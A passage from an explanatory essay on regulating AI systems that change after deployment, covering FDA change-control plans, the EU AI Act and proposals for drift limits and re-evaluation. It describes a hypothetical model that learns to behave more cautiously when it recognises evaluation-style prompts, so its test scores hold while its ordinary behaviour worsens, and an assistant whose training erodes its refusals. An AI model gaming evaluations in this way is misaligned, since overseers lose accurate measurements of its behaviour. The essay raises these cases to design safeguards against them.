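According to the FDA, a modified version becomes eligible as a predicate once the agency has cleared it in a later submission. The manufacturer summarises the changes made under the plan in that submission, so that reviewers understand how the device now performs. The FDA doesn't intend to reassess whether those changes were adequate. Requiring clearance prevents unreviewed versions from becoming anchors, but a series of reviewed versions can still move step by step, as the KD limit allows.

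The plans can cover models that update themselves without human approval, which the FDA calls continuous learning. The agency says these are more complex and suggests that manufacturers set limits on the range of automatic updates, but it doesn't prescribe a distance or a formula. When the first final edition appeared in late 2024, Healthcare Dive quoted an FDA official, Jessica Paulsen, as saying that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, so the rules for self-updating devices were largely untested.

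They would also be hard to apply to a general chatbot. A program that looks for tumours in scans has a defined purpose, and its manufacturer can measure how many tumours it misses. The FDA wants plans to contain a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify. A developer who trains a chatbot on user feedback can describe the training method in advance, but not everything the model will learn from it.

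The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also allows for planned changes. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes that its provider determined in advance and documented for the initial conformity assessment don't count as a "substantial modification". An unplanned change does count, and requires a new conformity assessment, if it affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose it was assessed for. The compliance test is more like an absolute pass mark than a limit on distance, since it depends on whether the system still meets the requirements rather than how much it has changed.

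### When an approval lapses

These rules treat a change as an event that someone can assess. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers models that change continuously during use. An evaluation of a frozen model remains valid until the developer releases an update. If the model learns from every interaction, the evaluation gradually stops matching the system people are using, and no particular interaction marks the start of a new version.

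The piece illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant. Users sometimes object when it refuses a request, and many have legitimate reasons for asking, such as testing the security of their own systems. If training rewards the assistant for satisfying users, it learns that an objection usually means it should comply. Over thousands of interactions it refuses less often, even though no one has attacked it. Training is pushing the assistant in one direction, so the original test of refusals would become more and more misleading.

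The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests, as one remedy, setting a limit on how far a model may drift from its evaluated version and automatically re-evaluating it when it exceeds that limit. This is a sensible basis for deciding when to consider a new anchor because drift prompts a review, unlike in the language-switching experiment, where resets were automatic.

Distance from the anchor is a better trigger for a review than elapsed time or the number of updates, because a developer can measure it without knowing the model's bias. In the one-dimensional process without a pull, a model with no bias typically reaches a distance of 40 after 1,600 updates, while a model with a bias of only 0.05 per update gets there after about 625. A review every 1,600 updates would therefore come about 975 updates too late for the second model.

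A maximum interval between reviews is still useful as a backstop, because a distance measured on one set of prompts can miss changes on others. The distance that triggers a review should be lower than the hard limit on drift. Otherwise the model would reach the limit before reviewers finished, and the developer would have to pause updates until they did.

The approval would then need to state its limits. It could name the tested checkpoint, the largest permitted distance from it, the prompts on which to measure that distance, and a date when the approval expires even if the model has barely changed. The developer could update the model freely within those limits, but would otherwise have to return to the approved checkpoint or request a new review.

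Constant testing doesn't fully solve the problem. If the model also learns from its test conversations, it can learn to pass the tests rather than to behave safely. The Oxford piece describes a model that becomes more cautious when it is asked the formal, systematic questions typical of an evaluation. Its scores would then stay the same while its behaviour in ordinary use got worse. All three rules for approving an anchor could fail in this case, because each depends on measurements of the model's behaviour.

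Developers can reduce this risk by keeping test conversations out of the training data and by using prompts that resemble ordinary use. The FDA similarly asks medical device manufacturers to keep test data away from the people and processes that develop the model, and to explain how they will prevent repeated use of the same data from biasing the results.

The Oxford piece also proposes checking the model's internal mechanisms. If researchers knew which features of the network produce refusals, they could check after each batch of updates whether those features were still intact. This might take less work than testing thousands of prompts, and might reveal damage before the model's answers change. But current methods describe a model at one moment, and researchers don't yet have mature ways to follow a mechanism through millions of updates. For now, such checks could prompt an early review,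 but developers still need behavioural tests to decide whether to move the anchor.
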